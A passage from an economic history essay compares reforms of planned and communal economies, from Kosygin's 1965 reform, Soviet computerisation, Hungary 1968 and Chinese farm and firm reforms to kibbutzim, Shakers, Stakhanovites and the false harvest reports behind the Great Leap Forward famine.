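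Alexei Kosygin, who became prime minister after Khrushchev's fall, extended parts of this scheme to the rest of industry (Kosygin 1965, *On Improving Industrial Management*). He wanted to judge enterprises less by gross output and more by profitability, sales and quality, because unwanted shoes in a warehouse count as output but not as sales. According to Baydakov and Mau, in *Three attempts at market reform of the Soviet economy*, the government cut the number of centrally set targets by a factor of about 3.5. Enterprises could also keep part of their profits to invest or to reward their staff.

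Under Kosygin's reform, the centre still decided most of what enterprises made, who supplied them and what they charged. The reform also abolished Khrushchev's regional councils and brought back the ministries. In *Kosygin's Proposals for Reorganizing Soviet Economic Management*, a memorandum on his speech, the CIA observed that he had offered no revolutionary plan.

Fixed prices made profit a poor guide. Most prices dated from decrees of the 1940s and 1950s, so an enterprise could owe its profit to an old price list. In 1967 the government revised wholesale prices to cover costs and provide a standard return. The revision made profits less arbitrary, but prices still did not rise when goods ran short.

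Suppose a factory can turn a ton of steel into 10 ploughs, at a profit of 5 rubles each, or 40 spare parts, at a profit of 50 kopecks each. The ploughs bring in 50 rubles and the parts 20, so the director makes ploughs, even if half the district's tractors are idle for lack of parts. If the farms could offer more for parts, his incentive would change. Under Kosygin's rules they could not, so a stronger reward for profit only gave him more reason to make ploughs.

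Directors also needed approval from above to spend the money their enterprises kept, because planners had already promised most of the cement and machines to others. Bonuses still depended on meeting and beating the plan, so directors had reason to hide capacity and fear the ratchet effect.

Growth did pick up, and Baydakov and Mau cite estimates of 3.5 to 5.5 percent a year for the 1966–70 five-year plan. But it is hard to say how much of this came from the reform. Enterprises joined the new system gradually, and Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Problems of Raising Efficiency*, an early Soviet assessment, acknowledged that too few had joined, and too recently, for lasting gains to show. People often cited rising profits as proof of success, but the new wholesale prices would have raised many enterprises' profits even if nobody had worked better.

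Incomes grew faster than the supply of goods, and by the early 1970s shortages had become permanent in the Soviet Union. Baydakov and Mau argue that enterprises with more freedom preferred raising pay immediately to investing for later returns. The reform probably made this incentive problem worse.

Kosygin said Gosplan and the Ministry of Finance had "in essence, ruined economic reform". Other ministries also resisted, especially in the defence industry. Brezhnev, according to his family, feared that even small economic freedoms would lead to chaos. His fears grew in 1968, when reformers in Czechoslovakia combined markets with demands for democracy. The following year, a senior planner named Anatoly Bachurin proposed letting large exporters deal directly with foreign customers. In a letter to the Politburo, the foreign trade minister called him "the Soviet Ota Šik", after the economist behind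 the Czechoslovak reforms. Later, rising oil prices brought in enough money for the leaders to put off further change.

Not all directors wanted more freedom. In a survey of 250 Siberian directors whose enterprises had moved to the new system, fewer than 20 percent wanted to set their own prices and only half wanted to make their own investment decisions. Soviet producers had always pressed for higher prices, but a director who set his own would also take the blame if nobody bought. He may have preferred to argue for a better price with an official who would share the responsibility.

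### Computers for the same planners

The Soviet Union came closest to changing information alone with its programme to install computers throughout the economy, which began in earnest in 1966. The programme was expected to cost 24.5 billion rubles by 1985, according to the CIA's *Enterprise-Level Computing in the Soviet Economy* (1987), which an outside contractor compiled largely from Soviet publications.

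Factories had to do many calculations to prepare their plans. At one Moscow electrical works, the yearly plan ran to more than 8,000 documents containing 4 million items of data. A large enterprise could spend six months preparing such a plan and another three or four recalculating it when the ministry changed its mind.

After two decades, only 8.4 percent of the country's roughly 44,000 industrial enterprises had a computerised management system, although about a third of those with more than 500 employees did. Poor equipment was part of the reason, since the most common mainframes broke down about once a week. But by the mid-1980s equipment was no longer users' main complaint, and the CIA study concluded that the economic system around the computers mattered more.

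Many directors had good reason not to want a working information system. They needed to hide capacity, hoard stocks and sometimes count next month's output in this month's report. With paper records, a director whose figures did not match could blame a clerk's arithmetic. A computer that compared stocks, wages and output would leave him "naked before his critics". Seligman (1985) also reported in *The Great Soviet Computer Screw-Up* that managers had many reasons to avoid effective information systems.

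Other problems would have affected an honest director just as much. Enterprises had to request metals 125 days before the year began, but most learned what they would be making only about a month before it. The computer could multiply steel per tractor by the number of tractors exactly, but the number of tractors was a guess. At a television factory in Lvov, a new system tracked production to the minute, but planners scheduled supplies only to within three or four months, and the time workers lost hardly changed.

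The norms in the computer's files also caused trouble. If a foreman found a way to use less metal in each part, he could make more parts, but the computer kept scheduling the old number until someone changed the norm. In almost all the factories, the foreman could not change it himself.

Accurate figures did not always help the enterprise that supplied them. The Barnaul Radio Factory had one of the best-known computer systems in the country, but its ministry kept cutting its requests for supplies, even when accurate computer reports supported them. A ministry used to padded requests had little reason to trust a printout, since the factory could have entered false figures. In the oil industry, the ministry divided its own target among enterprises even though none could meet its share. Workers ignored the computers' optimal plans and followed the official ones, which determined their bonuses.

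Where people had reason to use the calculations, the gains were modest. The Barnaul factory raised output by 7 percent through optimal planning. The fishing ministry let trawler captains choose among computed plans, and the plans they used were 3 to 4 percent better than traditional ones but 7 to 8 percent worse than the best available. Enthusiasts chose these examples, so typical gains were probably smaller. But the examples concern choices within one factory or fleet, so they don't show what better allocation between industries might have been worth.

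Viktor Glushkov, a computer scientist who headed an institute of cybernetics in Kiev, wanted to address that larger problem. His proposed network, known by its Russian initials, OGAS, would have linked the computers of enterprises, ministries and planners across the country. Planners estimated it would need about 200 regional computer centres, 2,500 centres belonging to branches of industry, and 22,000 others.

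Glushkov presented his plan for the OGAS network to the Politburo on 1 October 1970, as the historian Benjamin Peters recounts in CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet*. Brezhnev and Kosygin had promised to back him, according to the New East Digital Archive, but neither attended. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, argued against the plan. A party congress endorsed OGAS in principle in 1971, but nobody built the full network.

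Much of the opposition came from bodies that the network was meant to serve. Gosplan and the Central Statistical Administration each wanted to control the computer centres. *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015), historian Slava Gerovitch's Nautilus article, describes ministries that behaved like separate fiefdoms and built systems that could not exchange data. Some market-minded economists also disliked the project because it would have strengthened central control. *InterNyet* (Gerovitch 2008) traces the proposals through the government and treats politics as a greater obstacle than technology.

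According to Kushnirsky (1982), Gosplan never put the results of economic models directly into its plans, although its officials could consider them when setting targets.

The computers produced a great deal of paper. Nautilus reports that about 4 billion documents a year circulated in the Soviet economy in the early 1970s and about 800 billion, or 3,000 for each citizen, in the mid-1980s. The two figures probably count different things, since a 200-fold rise in so few years is unlikely. Even with the computers, a factory manager still needed more than 60 signatures to produce an ordinary flat iron.

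We can therefore learn little from the programme about how well a planner with good data and fast computers could have done. The computers received figures from the same people as before, who could still expect trouble for telling the truth. The incentive explanation fits most of the resistance, while the information explanation fits the late orders and outdated norms, which would have spoiled the calculations even if every director had welcomed the machines.

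### Hungary without compulsory targets

On 1 January 1968 the Hungarian government went further than Kosygin had, ending compulsory output targets for state enterprises and central allocation of most materials. Enterprises could choose their products and suppliers, and were supposed to seek profit. The government freed some prices but still controlled many others.

In *The Hungarian Reform Process* (1986), János Kornai concluded that the state had mostly replaced direct control with indirect control. Ministries still appointed and dismissed directors, and could tell them informally what the ministry wanted. Officials also adjusted taxes, subsidies, credit and prices to suit individual firms, so directors now bargained over these instead of targets.

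Kornai and his colleague Ágnes Matits used company accounts to group firms by profitability before and after the state's taxes and subsidies. In 1982, roughly three-quarters of the manufacturing firms that made a loss before taxes and subsidies made a profit after them. Fewer than one in ten of the most profitable firms stayed in the top group.

A Hungarian director who saved 10 million forints could expect to lose much of it, while one who wasted 10 million could expect help. Both therefore had more to gain from cultivating the officials who set their taxes than from cutting costs. This problem, known as the soft budget constraint, persisted after compulsory planning ended.

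Some of this redistribution may have been sensible, because official prices distorted profits in Hungary too. But officials needed to know which firms deserved help, and a director asking for it had an incentive to claim that his firm did.

Kornai thought the reform had partly succeeded. Hungarian consumers found more in the shops than most of their neighbours did, and cooperative farms, household plots and small private businesses did well. State firms had gained contacts and could use their own knowledge of suppliers and customers, but they had less reason to use either well than firms that could go bankrupt.

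### Chinese farms

Ivan Khudenko's Soviet farm experiments suggested that small groups could do far better than large ones. According to figures quoted by Baydakov and Mau, the Ilyinsky state farm in Kazakhstan harvested 2.9 times as much grain in his first season, with 85 employees instead of 863 and two managers instead of 132. That would be about 29 times as much grain per employee, but the same account says productivity rose almost 20 times, so the figures may be unreliable. A few years after Khudenko died, China changed how hundreds of millions of people farmed.

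Chinese villagers had worked in production teams, typically of 20 to 30 households. Each member earned points for work, and the team shared its income according to points. Leaders could see who turned up but not how carefully they weeded. If 50 people shared a harvest equally and one saved 50 kilograms of rice by working extra evenings, his own share would rise by 1 kilogram.

In the late 1970s some villages in Anhui, a poor province in eastern China, began to divide the land among households, at first without permission. Under what became the household responsibility system, a family farmed its own plot, delivered a fixed amount to the state and the collective, and kept or sold the rest. About 1 percent of production teams had switched by 1979, 45 percent by 1981 and 98 percent by 1983.

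The state also raised prices in 1979. It increased the price of compulsory grain deliveries by 20 percent, and raised the premium for grain delivered beyond the required amount from 30 to 50 percent. If the basic price had been 100 yuan a ton, an extra ton would have brought in 130 yuan before the change and 180 yuan after it, or 38 percent more. Farmers therefore had two new reasons to grow more in the same years.

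In *The Impact of China's Economic Reforms on Agricultural Productivity Growth*, John McMillan, John Whalley and Lijing Zhu (1989) tried to separate the effect of higher prices from that of the contracts. Using national figures and a model of a peasant who decides how hard to work, they attributed 78 percent of the growth in productivity between 1978 and 1984 to the contracts and 22 percent to prices. But because they had one series of figures for the whole country, these shares also include the effects of anything else that raised productivity in those years.

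Chinese provinces switched from collective to household farming at different speeds, which let Justin Yifu Lin compare them in *Rural Reforms and Agricultural Growth in China* (1992). He used data for 28 provinces from 1970 to 1987 to relate crop output to land, labour, capital, fertiliser, prices and the share of teams that had adopted household farming. A complete switch was associated with about 20 percent more output from the same inputs. The switch accounted for almost half of the roughly 42 percent rise in total crop output between 1978 and 1984. Higher state prices also helped, mostly because farmers used more inputs.

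These results are closer than they look, because the 78 percent that McMillan and his colleagues found is a share of productivity growth, while Lin's "almost half" is a share of growth in total output, much of which came from extra inputs such as fertiliser.

Later researchers gave other causes more weight. Shenggen Fan (1991) estimated that institutional change accounted for only about a quarter of the growth in farm output between 1965 and 1985, though his period includes many years before the reform. Jikun Huang and Scott Rozelle (1996) found that new technology, such as hybrid rice, explained a large part of the growth in rice yields, and argued that studies that left it out overestimated the reform's effect. Bin Zhang and Colin Carter (1997) found that good weather also contributed to the growth in grain output.

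Lin's method partly addresses this criticism. He had already allowed for fertiliser, and good weather or new seeds that reached the whole country at once cannot explain why provinces that switched sooner gained sooner. But seeds and weather also differed between provinces. Anhui, which switched early, had suffered a severe drought in 1978, and its recovery could look like an effect of the reform. On the other hand, some farmers probably bought more fertiliser because they could now keep the extra harvest. Part of the growth Lin credited to fertiliser would then be due to the reform.

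None of these estimates separates the effect of better incentives from that of better use of local knowledge. McMillan and his colleagues attributed the contracts' effect to incentives, but the contracts, like the Soviet link experiments, also let the people who knew the land make decisions.

The early contracts may help separate the effect of better incentives from that of local decisions. In some villages, the team still planned the crops and shared out income, but rewarded each household for the output of its plot. In others, households made nearly all the decisions. If yields rose as much under the first kind of contract as under the second, better incentives probably explain most of the gain. A larger rise under the second kind would suggest that local decisions mattered too, although those households also kept more of what they grew. Researchers cannot make this comparison with provincial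 totals, but they might be able to with village records.

### Bonuses in Chinese state firms

Factories changed more slowly. During the 1980s the Chinese government let state firms decide more of their own output and keep a larger share of any extra profit. Theodore Groves, Yongmiao Hong, John McMillan and Barry Naughton (1994) studied the results in *Autonomy and Incentives in Chinese State Enterprises*, using a survey of 769 firms in four provinces that covered 1980 to 1989.

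Managers in firms given more autonomy paid more in bonuses and hired more workers on fixed-term contracts, who were easier to let go. Productivity rose significantly where bonuses and contract workers increased. Workers' incomes and the firms' investment also rose, but managers' pay did not, and firms with more autonomy tended not to send more money to the state.

This is better evidence about incentives than most of the Soviet cases provide, because it follows the chain from autonomy to bonuses to productivity. Still, officials may have given more autonomy to firms that were already improving, or firms may have paid bonuses because they had done well. Wing Thye Woo and colleagues (1994), by contrast, found that the productivity of state firms grew little or not at all between 1984 and 1988. Much of the disagreement concerns how to correct firms' accounts for rising prices. Both findings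 could be true, since firms that paid larger bonuses could have improved while the average firm did not.

Directors also had better information. By the mid-1980s many state firms could sell whatever they made above their plan at close to market prices. Unlike a Soviet director under Kosygin's rules, a director deciding whether to make one more ton could see roughly what it was worth to buyers, so his bonus gave him a reason to make things that people wanted.

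The reforms with the clearest gains changed both rewards and who had the right to decide, and let at least some prices respond to demand. Because these changes came together, these reforms are also the hardest to use for separating the incentive and information explanations. The same changes might have achieved less in Soviet industry than in China, which was much poorer and more rural than the Soviet Union.

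| Reform | What changed | What stayed the same | What followed | Main difficulty in drawing a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordzhonikidze, 1931–33 | Factories arranged some supplies themselves | Controlled prices, soft budgets, very high investment | Panic and inflated orders, then a return to central control | Lasted only a few months |
| Kosygin, 1965 | Fewer targets; rewards for sales and profit | Central supply and prices; bonuses tied to the plan | Somewhat faster growth, then worse shortages | Profit was a poor measure |
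| Soviet computers, from 1966 | Faster calculation in some enterprises | Who supplied the figures and who gave the orders | Modest local gains; no national network | The data hardly improved |
| Hungary, 1968 | No compulsory targets; direct dealing between firms | Rescue of loss-makers; many controlled prices | Better-stocked shops; levelled profits | Officials still intervened informally |
| Chinese farms, 1979–84 | Households kept the surplus and made most decisions | Compulsory deliveries; collective ownership of land | Crop output up about 42 percent, almost half of it from the switch on Lin's estimate | Incentives and local decisions changed together; so did prices, seeds and weather |
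| Chinese state firms, 1980s | More autonomy, retained profits and bonuses | State ownership; part of the plan | Higher productivity where bonuses rose | Better firms may have gained autonomy first; market prices also spread |

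## Does a shared ideology stop people shirking?

Soviet reforms from the 1930s to the 1980s mostly tried to make self-interest serve the plan. Many socialists had hoped that people would instead work for the common good without extra pay. The Soviet Union was a poor place to test this hope, because most of its citizens had not chosen socialism and could not leave. Israel's kibbutzim are a fairer test, because their members joined or stayed voluntarily, owned everything in common and received equal shares of the income, whatever work they did.

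Young Jewish immigrants, mostly from Eastern Europe, founded the first kibbutz, Degania, in 1910. Most of the others followed in the 1930s and 1940s, and by 1995 about 120,000 people lived in 268 kibbutzim. The founders wanted to create a "new human being" who would care more about the group than about himself. Members ate in a common dining hall, raised their children in shared houses and used no cash among themselves.

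Abramitzky (2011), in *Lessons from the Kibbutz on the Equality-Incentives Trade-Off*, gives three reasons why an economist would expect a kibbutz to fail. First, members gain little from working hard. In a kibbutz of average size, with 440 members, extra work worth 440 shekels adds 1 shekel to the worker's own share. Second, the most able members have reason to leave because they can earn more elsewhere. Third, people with poor prospects have reason to join.

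### How hard members worked

In the Israeli censuses of 1961, 1972, 1983 and 1995, kibbutz members aged 25 to 64 worked longer weeks on average than other Jewish Israelis, both urban and rural. Part of the gap may come from what counted as work, since cooking and childcare were jobs in a kibbutz, while city families did much of this unpaid at home.

The quality of work is harder to measure than the hours. In surveys from 2003 and 2005, when many kibbutzim had introduced unequal pay, members of kibbutzim with more equal pay gave lower ratings to the work ethic where they lived. This held even when Abramitzky compared kibbutzim of similar wealth, though the ratings did not fall steadily with each step towards equality. He suggests that social pressure worked better on hours than on quality because neighbours can easily see whether someone has turned up, but not whether he is doing the job well.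 This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the surveys record opinions about colleagues and the censuses compare different groups in different years.

Kibbutz members had many chances to watch each other because they lived beside their workmates, ate with them and heard the gossip about them. Much of the work was also easy to check. For example, anyone could count the bags of oranges a picker had filled. A veteran of Degania recalled that nobody reproached one man who had shirked, but the atmosphere around him at dinner was so bad that he left the next morning. Kibbutzim rarely expelled or fined anyone, but they rewarded respected workers with a turn as treasurer or farm manager.

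Observation helped less where taking a little extra did not look like shirking. According to Braude's (2019) review of Abramitzky's *The Mystery of the Kibbutz*, members overused the free laundry. They did not see washing a nearly clean shirt as a betrayal of socialism. Members wanted their kibbutz to succeed, but they also wanted clean shirts, interesting jobs and good prospects for their children. Their ideology gave them less motive to shirk than most employees have, but it did not give them identical goals.

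### Who joined and who left

Kibbutz founders had spent years together in youth movements and training, and later groups of recruits came from similar backgrounds. Individual applicants had to live on a kibbutz for a year or two before the members voted on them. From the mid-1980s a central organisation also turned away people with especially little education or skill.

Abramitzky followed the same people from the 1983 census to the 1995 census. Of 16,789 people who lived outside the kibbutzim in 1983 and reported their earnings, only 90 had joined one by 1995. Before joining, these 90 had earned about 20 percent less than those who did not join. They were no less educated, probably because the kibbutzim had screened for education, which was easier to check than the reasons for an applicant's low pay. But they had earned less than other people with similar qualifications.

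Over the same period, 343 of 1,577 kibbutz members left, or 22 percent. *The Limits of Equality* (Abramitzky 2007), a draft of an article published the following year, estimates that having at least a high-school education raised a member's chance of leaving by 9.8 percentage points. People in managerial and academic jobs were over 8 points more likely to leave. Educated people left other rural areas for the cities too, but the pattern was stronger in the kibbutzim. Braude warns against generalising from these years, which included a severe financial crisis.

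Overall, however, kibbutz members were less likely to leave than other rural Israelis. One reason is that a member who left gave up nearly all his share of the common property. In Abramitzky's model, this loss can keep even the most able members from leaving. Suppose half the members could earn 100 shekels a day outside and the other half 40, and that each produces as much inside as they could earn outside. Equal sharing gives everyone 70. If the houses, swimming pool and other common property are worth another 35 a day to each member, everyone gets 105 by staying, which is more than the most able could earn outside.

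If the common property is worth only 15, equal sharing gives everyone 85, and the able members leave. The kibbutz can keep them by giving them 100 and the others 70. Ideology can also keep them, since an able member who values life among his comrades at 20 a day will stay for 85. In this example, the kibbutz depends more on its members' convictions as it gets poorer.

Kibbutzim also made leaving less attractive by limiting what members could study, which left them less skilled than they might have been. For many years they did not allow college education at all. By the 1970s a member could study agronomy, which the kibbutz needed, but not law, which would have been just as useful to him in Tel Aviv.

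Equal sharing also seems to have discouraged study. After kibbutzim moved to unequal pay, their high-school students earned better grades and dropped out less often. A student who cared only about the kibbutz would have had as much reason to study under equal sharing, when all his future earnings would have gone to the community. But the founders' grandchildren had been born into this life rather than choosing it, and surveys found each generation less ideological than the one before.

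### Borrowing in good faith

In the early 1980s many kibbutzim borrowed heavily to expand their factories and to enlarge members' homes so that children could sleep there. Inflation was very high, and lenders often did not link the loans to prices. If a kibbutz borrowed 100 shekels and repaid 150 after prices had doubled, it repaid the equivalent of only 75 of the shekels it had borrowed. In 1985 the government stopped the inflation and interest rates rose steeply, which left many kibbutzim with debts they could not repay. Some also lost money when bank shares crashed or when their investment adviser went bankrupt.

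Many Israeli businesses made the same mistake, so it is weak evidence about communal life in particular, but it shows that a common goal does little to protect people from a bad forecast. The kibbutzim had also generously guaranteed one another's debts, which let each borrow on the whole movement's credit, much as a Soviet enterprise could count on its ministry.

In 1989 the government, the banks and the kibbutzim began to negotiate a rescue and set up a Kibbutz Arrangement Board. The lenders wrote off some loans and gave the kibbutzim longer to repay others. The settlement also ended the mutual guarantees, so each kibbutz had to live on its own resources, and living standards fell in many.

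By 2004 only about 15 percent of kibbutzim still shared income equally. Most had adopted a "safety net", under which members kept part of what they earned and shared the rest. In Abramitzky's draft, which covers 184 kibbutzim, one standard deviation more wealth after the crisis raised the estimated chance of keeping full equality from about 14 to 26 percent. Wealthier kibbutzim had also lost fewer members in the years when every kibbutz still shared equally.

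Kibbutzim in the Artzi movement, the more socialist of the two main federations, were also more likely to keep equal sharing, by about 10 percentage points in the draft and almost 20 in the 2011 article. But ideology, measured by how members voted, did not predict how many of them left. Wealth alone explained 14 percent of the variation in equality, ideology alone 6 percent, and the two together 17 percent.

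Abramitzky concludes that wealth mattered more than ideology. The crisis makes this more convincing because a kibbutz's losses depended largely on luck, such as the date of its loans, though some treasurers were also more careful than others. But his measures of ideology, votes for socialist parties and membership of a federation, barely show how much a particular milker cared about the cows, and crude measures usually make a cause look weaker than it is. Most of the variation remains unexplained.

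### Shakers and other communes

The Shakers, a Christian sect in the United States, shared more than most kibbutz members did. They were celibate, owned their property in common and confessed their sins to elders. Murray and Cosgel (1997) report in *Productivity and Market Integration in American Communal Dairying, 1830-1875* that each member received the same return for their labour: room, board, clothing and religious community.

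*Productivity of a Commune* (Cosgel and Murray, 1997) uses census records from 1850 to 1880 to compare Shaker farms and workshops with randomly chosen producers. In the published version, Cosgel and Murray conclude that the Shakers were generally as productive as their neighbours. Equal pay therefore did not ruin output, even over several decades. The comparison does not show how hard individual Shakers worked, since good land or good methods could have made up for some idleness. It also cannot separate the effect of faith from that of supervision, because Shakers confessed their wrongdoing to elders who were also their managers.

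Shared beliefs were not enough to keep most communes going. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, studied 83 nineteenth-century American communes and the demands each made on its members, such as giving up alcohol or private possessions. Religious communes tended to last longer than secular ones, and greater demands were associated with longer survival only among the religious communes.

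Strict rules can keep out shirkers, because someone who wants only free meals will not give up drink, property and marriage to get them. The rules may also strengthen the commitment of those who stay. But communes that lasted longer also had more time to add rules, so they would have more of them even without either effect.

The advantage of religion may also be smaller than it looks. Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, examined 454 modern American communes and found no significant direct effect of religion on survival after allowing for other differences. Larger communes, older ones and those that owned their land were more likely to survive. Land may have tied members to a commune as common property tied them to a kibbutz, or communes that could afford land may have been better off to begin with. Conditions had changed since the nineteenth century,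 so the two studies do not necessarily contradict each other.

### Enthusiasm in Soviet factories

The Soviet government tried to build the same commitment among millions of strangers. During the first five-year plan, which began in 1928, many young workers joined "shock brigades" that promised to beat their output norms, and factories competed to fulfil the plan early. Some brigades pooled their wages and divided them equally. Many of these volunteers believed they were building socialism.

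The shock-worker movement grew until membership meant little. Shock workers received better rations and other privileges, which gave people reason to claim the title without doing the work and managers reason to report that their factories were full of shock workers. Unlike the Shakers, who asked newcomers to give up nearly everything, the shock brigades offered them extra food at a time of shortage.

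Stalin turned against equal pay in June 1931. He told a meeting of industrial managers that in most enterprises at least 30 to 40 percent of the workers changed within half a year or less. He blamed this partly on wage equalisation, which gave unskilled workers no reason to learn a trade and sent skilled ones from factory to factory in search of a better offer. The kibbutzim also feared losing able people, but Soviet factories had no common property to keep them from leaving. Workers also had reason to move because housing and food were desperately short.

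After 1931 the government widened pay differences, and its next major campaign relied on money as well as zeal. In August 1935 a miner named Alexei Stakhanov cut 102 tons of coal in one shift, about 14 times his norm. Miners normally cut coal and propped up the roof themselves, but a party organiser had arranged for two other men to do the propping. Much of the record therefore came from a better division of labour rather than from Stakhanov's commitment to socialism.

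Workers in other industries also set records and earned far more than their colleagues. Managers gave these Stakhanovites the best tools and a steady flow of materials, sometimes at the expense of everyone else. In 1936 the government raised output norms across much of industry, so ordinary workers had to produce more for the same pay. Some of them abused or attacked Stakhanovites, whom they blamed for the change. The workers' enthusiasm had led to the ratchet effect, in which higher output brings higher targets. By 1940 the government was relying on criminal penalties to get people to work on time.

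### From hundreds of people to millions

No kibbutz grew large enough to show at what size its methods would stop working. Early members debated forming a single kibbutz for the whole country, but nobody tried it. Abramitzky found that larger kibbutzim were as likely as smaller ones to keep equal sharing. But they ranged only from fewer than 100 members to just over 1,000, and he thinks even the largest were small enough for social pressure to work. Kibbutz members can shame a shirker with silence at dinner because they all know him, but this would have little effect on a steelworker whose idleness delays a tractor for strangers 2,000 kilometres away.

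Kibbutz members could also leave, while Soviet citizens could not. The kibbutzim lost many able people this way, but the members who stayed were probably more committed on average, because those who had lost faith could go. The Soviet Union had to manage dissatisfied people who would have left a kibbutz.

Communes also had an easier information problem than Soviet planners. They sold their goods in ordinary markets, so they could use market prices and did not have to work out the value of goods for a whole country. A kibbutz deciding between oranges and machine parts could look up the price of each. The Shakers prized self-sufficiency, but *Responding to Price Signals in Communal Agriculture* (Murray and Cosgel, 1997) reports that they chose carefully which goods to buy and sell and which to make themselves.

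A common faith did not make local knowledge unnecessary either. According to Coşgel (2021), in *An Economic Approach to Religious Communes*, eastern and western Shakers farmed more like their neighbours than like each other. An Ohio Shaker who loyally copied Shakers in New York might still have planted the wrong crop.

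## Why did information collapse in the Great Leap Forward?

By the end of 1958, Chinese peasants, unlike kibbutz members, could neither leave their collective farms nor sell their crops at market prices. That year the Communist Party merged the farms into people's communes of several thousand households each, with public dining halls that served free meals. The communes were part of the Great Leap Forward, party leader Mao Zedong's campaign to make China a great industrial power. Mao had declared in November 1957 that the country would overtake Britain in fifteen years. The campaign led to a famine that lasted until 1961 and, by most estimates, killed tens of millions of people, partly because officials kept reporting grain that did not exist.

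### From record harvests to famine

About 41 million workers, a fifth of the agricultural labour force, left farming between 1957 and 1958, many of them to make iron and steel. Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, also blame the communes for weakening peasants' incentive to work, and free meals for encouraging people to eat more and waste food.

Local officials competed to announce record harvests, which people called "sputniks" after the Soviet satellite. On 8 June 1958 a commune in Henan province claimed a wheat yield of about 15 tons per hectare. By September Qinghai had claimed 64 tons, and Guangdong had claimed a rice yield of about 450 tons, or 45 kilograms per square metre. The true average for all grain that year was about 1.6 tons per hectare.

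Provincial totals were less absurd but still very inaccurate. Fan and colleagues compare the totals that 22 provinces claimed for 1958 with figures that statisticians corrected after the famine.

| Province | Claimed harvest (million tons) | Corrected harvest (million tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Shandong | 50.0 | 12.3 |
| Sichuan | 45.0 | 22.5 |
| Hunan | 45.0 | 24.6 |
| Jilin | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| All 22 provinces | 417 | 186 |

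The leaders knew that some of these claims were false. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier for agriculture, sent Mao an estimate that allowed for exaggeration. He put the national harvest at 425 million tons and guaranteed at least 375 million. The corrected figure is 200 million tons.

Mao and his colleagues began to worry about what to do with so much grain. Mao proposed planting less to rest the soil, and the area sown fell from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959. China also exported a record 4.16 million tons of grain in 1959. At 200 kilograms a person, that would have fed about 20 million people for a year.

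The state was the only legal buyer of grain, and from 1953 to 1957 it usually took nearly 30 percent of the harvest. In 1959 the harvest fell by 15 percent, but the state collected 14.5 percent more than the year before (Fan and colleagues also give the increase as 10 percent). If it took 30 percent in 1958, it must have taken about 40 percent in 1959. The grain left in the countryside would have dropped from about 140 million tons to 102 million, before counting what the state sold back to villages. Thomas Bernstein's *Stalinism, Famine, and Chinese Peasants* also describes the state taking a rising share of a falling harvest, and officials later admitting that they had collected grain where there was not enough.

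Urban growth, as well as false reports, contributed to these collections. According to *Comparing the Soviet and Chinese Famines* (2016), China's cities had 16.5 million more people to feed by 1959.

Estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond the number expected in normal years, differ widely. Fan and colleagues use official population data to estimate about 4.1 million in 1959, 10.1 million in 1960 and 2.1 million in 1961. Estimates in the earlier studies they cite range from 16 to 30 million, and the Association for Asian Studies' *China's Great Leap Forward* gives about 30 million. The historian Frank Dikötter, who used secret party and police reports, estimates at least 45 million between 1958 and 1962. Official statistics probably missed some deaths, but the secret reports came from the same officials who had misreported the grain.

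### One harvest on its way up and back

Several small exaggerations can add up to a very large one. Suppose a commune harvests 4,000 tons of grain. The work teams report 20 percent too much, the commune's leaders add 25 percent to that figure, and the county adds another third. The province receives a figure of 8,000 tons, twice the real harvest, although nobody has added more than a third. Sichuan's total for 1958 was inflated by about this much.

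The state then sets a quota of 30 percent of the harvest it believes in.

| Harvest the state believes in (tons) | Quota (tons) | Left to eat (tons) | Grain per person per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 (the truth) | 1,200 | 2,400 | 660 grams |
| 6,000 (the report, cut by a quarter) | 1,800 | 1,800 | 490 grams |
| 8,000 (the report) | 2,400 | 1,200 | 330 grams |

A kilogram of grain provides about 3,500 kilocalories, so 330 grams a day provides about 1,150, less than half of what a farm worker needs. People would still go hungry if a sceptical planner reduced the reported harvest by a quarter. If next year's harvest is 15 percent smaller and nobody dares to report less than 8,000 tons, only 160 grams a day will be left for each person.

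The example describes a badly hit place. Nationally, the state took about 40 percent of the actual harvest in 1959, not 60 percent, and provinces sold some of that grain back to villages.

A Soviet director had reason to understate what his factory could make, because a good report raised his next target. Chinese officials exaggerated their harvests even though their reports raised the grain quota, probably because they got the credit for a record harvest while the peasants had to hand over the grain.

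A change in how the state set grain quotas made matters worse. From 1955 to 1957 it had based each quota on past yields and fixed it for three years, so a village that exaggerated its harvest did not immediately have to hand over more grain. In 1958 the state began to base quotas on the harvest it expected in the coming year, just as its expectations became unrealistic.

### What happened at Lushan

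Some leaders had doubts by the spring of 1959. According to Bevin Alexander's *The Great Famine*, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, visited Hunan and concluded that officials had inflated the production figures. Chen Yun, who helped direct economic planning, visited Henan and found that provincial officials were out of touch with the villages. Mao was concerned, but a revolt in Tibet distracted him.

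When the leaders met at Lushan in July and August 1959, Peng wrote Mao a letter criticising the Great Leap and the false reports of high yields. Mao removed him from office and began a new campaign against "rightists", the party's word for people it considered too cautious. The harvest was already falling, but local officials went on reporting high yields. Some admitted modest declines in 1960, but Fan and colleagues found none who volunteered that large numbers of people were starving.

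The lying began before the Lushan meeting. Mao had already removed the party leader of Henan in 1958 for being too cautious, and the most exaggerated claims date from that summer. Peng's letter at Lushan did not mention famine, but the leaders could still have corrected the quotas then, before the worst year. Peng's dismissal showed that even a defence minister could lose his post for questioning the figures.

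In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, at least a million people died between October 1959 and April 1960. Local leaders hid the famine and stopped refugees from leaving. Mao learned of it on 24 October 1960. He then sent colleagues to investigate and had to rely even on his bodyguards, whom he asked to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. Stalin, by contrast, had kept Gosplan partly because he wanted someone who would tell him the truth.

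Liu Shaoqi, the party's second-ranking leader, spent two months in his home area of Hunan in early 1961 and realised how bad things were. The government then cut quotas, sent millions of workers back to the countryside and imported 5.8 million tons of grain that year, up from 66,000 in 1960. Excess deaths fell by about four-fifths.

### Did ambition cause the excessive collections?

Kung and Chen (2011) argued in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* that provincial leaders took too much grain to advance their careers. They compared provinces whose leaders were full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces whose leaders were alternate members, one rank below. Farley (2011) explains in *Displays of Loyalty* that almost nobody could enter the Politburo, the small committee above them, unless they had joined the revolution early. Full members therefore had little chance of further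 promotion, but alternate members could still become full members.

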